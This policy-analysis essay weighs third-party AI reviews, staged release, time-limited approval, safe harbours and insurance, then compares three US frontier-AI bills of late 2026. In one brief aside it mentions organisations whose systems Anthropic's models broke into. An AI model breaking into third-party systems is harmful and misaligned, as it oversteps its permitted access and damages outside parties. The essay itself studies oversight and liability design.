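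BSA is still right that missing standards make reviews less accurate. Without a reliable method, reviewers overlook more bad systems, which lowers *s*, and reject more good ones, which raises *f*. The problem goes beyond a shortage of published documents. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes reliable evaluations as "notoriously difficult" to construct and notes that experts hardly agree on the main risks. In the example, a less accurate review is worth its cost only if the harm exceeds $160 million, compared with about $24 million for a more accurate one.

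Reviewers can, however, limit false alarms without waiting for standards. They could block only systems with a definite fault, such as a medical chatbot whose overdose filter doesn't work, and let doubtful cases through with a warning. Suppose they still detect only 40 per cent of unacceptable systems but wrongly block 5 per cent of acceptable ones. In the first row, the review would add $4.1 million instead of losing $0.4 million. Premise six therefore depends partly on what a law requires reviewers to do when they are unsure.

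The calculation leaves out three effects that could change its result.

The calculation above treats the share of unacceptable systems as fixed, but developers may take more care because they expect a review. If even the blunt review led them to reduce that share from 10 to 8 per cent, the reduction would add about $1.7 million in the first row, before counting the cost of the extra care. Shavell's model is about this kind of deterrence.

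Reviewers may also learn from early, clumsy reviews how to do better ones, and NTIA expected requirements to help produce standards in this way. Twenty blunt reviews that each lose $0.4 million cost $8 million in total, and a single sharp review later would more than repay that. But reviewers will only learn this if someone collects the results and compares methods. New York has required bias audits for years without much of either happening.

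Review is worth less when it creates false reassurance. A hospital might stop checking a chatbot's advice once an outside reviewer has approved it, and a bad system could then do more damage than it would have without approval. If the harm from wrongly approved systems rose from $150 million to $200 million, the blunt review would lose $3.4 million, while the sharp one would still add $9.1 million. The blunt review's value falls further because it approves more bad systems.

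### Designs that combine the approaches

**Staged release** starts with a few users, and the developer expands access if nothing goes wrong. If, in the third row, 5 per cent of users get each system first and their experience exposes four in five unacceptable systems before the others get access, the average harm from an unacceptable system that reaches users falls from $300 million to $72 million. If the delay costs nothing, release without review changes from a loss of $12 million to a gain of $10.8 million, and release after a sharp review gains $14.7 million. Release after a blunt review gains $7.3 million, less than release without review, because the first stage catches most of the unacceptable systems that the review would have caught.

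A staged release loses these gains if the first users don't encounter the danger, as can happen with deliberate misuse or a bias that is detectable only across many cases. A catastrophe could also happen during the first stage. Staging therefore suits faults that are common, visible and individually small, but it can't replace tests for rare abuse.

**Time-limited approval** lets a developer sell a system for a set period, such as a year. The developer must then show evidence from real use or withdraw the system. Under ordinary monitoring, a regulator has to discover a problem before it can act. With time-limited approval, the developer loses its approval if it can't show how the system has performed, so it has a reason to keep logs and follow up on what happened to users. For the hiring tool, the evidence could be a year of selection rates.

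The objection to a one-year approval is that renewal could become a formality. By the end of the year, 300 hospitals may depend on the chatbot, and a regulator that refused renewal would disrupt their work based on incomplete data. A year is also a long time for a product that changes every month, so the approval would need something like the FDA's change plans to cover updates. Expiry also does little to limit the use of open-weight models, because copies keep running after the approval ends.

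**Safe harbours** protect people from some lawsuits if they meet a stated condition. A safe harbour for developers, like the one in California's SB 813, rewards those that accept outside review. But it can undo the effect that Kolstad and colleagues describe, in which a low legal minimum works because a court may still demand more. They note that no American court at the time treated compliance with an agency's rules as a complete defence. If light testing fully protected the chatbot's developer, its expected cost in the example would fall to zero and it would have no reason to test thoroughly. A legislature could avoid this by letting courts treat a good review as evidence of care that the victim can rebut.

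Reviewers need protection because a researcher who breaks a chatbot's filter to show that it can be broken may violate the developer's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for auditing and safety research done in good faith, provided the auditors follow established best practices. That condition is hard to apply while the profession is young and has few established practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which a victim can sue neither the developer nor the auditor.

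**Insurance** helps when developers can't pay for the damage they cause. The chatbot's developer had $20 million and an even chance of being sued, so it acted as if $10 million were at stake. If the law made it buy $50 million of cover, victims could collect up to $70 million, and the developer would have reason to act as if $35 million were at stake. This works only if the insurer charges careful developers less. If every developer pays the same premium, insurance removes the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the damage.

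To charge clients different premiums, the insurer would need much the same tests as an auditor. It has more reason to be strict, since it loses money when it misjudges a client. But insurers have almost no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, and some would rather not cover AI risks at all. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to resolve insurers' pending requests to exclude such risks from policies, and to require explicit AI cover when they buy from frontier companies. Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit from that requirement. Even a well-designed policy limits how much the insurer pays out, so developers would still have too little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

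### The federal bills of late 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three substantial proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

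| Proposal | Who tests | Conditions for release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval first | Slow or mistaken approvals keep good models from the public |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet safety standards set by the government | Most of it starts after 18 months |
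| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Verifiers may have little to enforce |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, depends most on the quality of its reviews. Under a licensing system, every false alarm keeps a useful model off the market, and a slow review delays its release. The Institute for Security and Technology warned of an earlier blueprint that a release gate is only as effective as the regulator's capacity allows, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If it fell behind, it would have to delay models it had no objection to or approve some it had barely examined. Hashim and colleagues point out that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already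 does. A published procedure would at least be easier to challenge than the current unpublished one.

Under the SAFE AI Act, developers couldn't choose lenient reviewers, because government staff would test the models, including before a company uses them internally. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing, given how few frontier labs there are. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would help organisations such as those whose systems Anthropic's models broke into, but not if the developer can't pay.

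The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues believe could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Officials would have to measure capability to enforce a limit, but METR's estimates for a single model ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, so a company could reasonably object to a penalty based on either figure.

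Timing is a more immediate weakness. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than three months after GPT-5.6 Sol, so several generations of models could appear before most of the Act applied. In the meantime, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a targeted power for serious and immediate danger. But the Secretary could use it only after learning of the danger, and most of the evaluators who might discover it would not have started work.

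The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill with duties that increase with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones. The revised version has at least partly abandoned that aim. The bill's supporters see the lack of fixed requirements as a strength. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

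In the Gujarat experiment, auditors who competed for the factories' business falsified readings to keep it, which is a warning about the first half of that plan. Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes might counter this, but the worst outcomes are rare, so a careless verifier could work for a decade before a model it approved caused a disaster, and might then be unable to pay for the damage.

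Many advocacy groups want more than the FRONTIER Act offers. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports, asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Among other things, companies would have to fix the faults that testers find, and testers would need measurement standards and a way to tell outsiders when a model fails. The FRONTIER Act's power to block a model is a last resort, but without binding safety standards, officials would have to decide for themselves when a model is dangerous enough to block.
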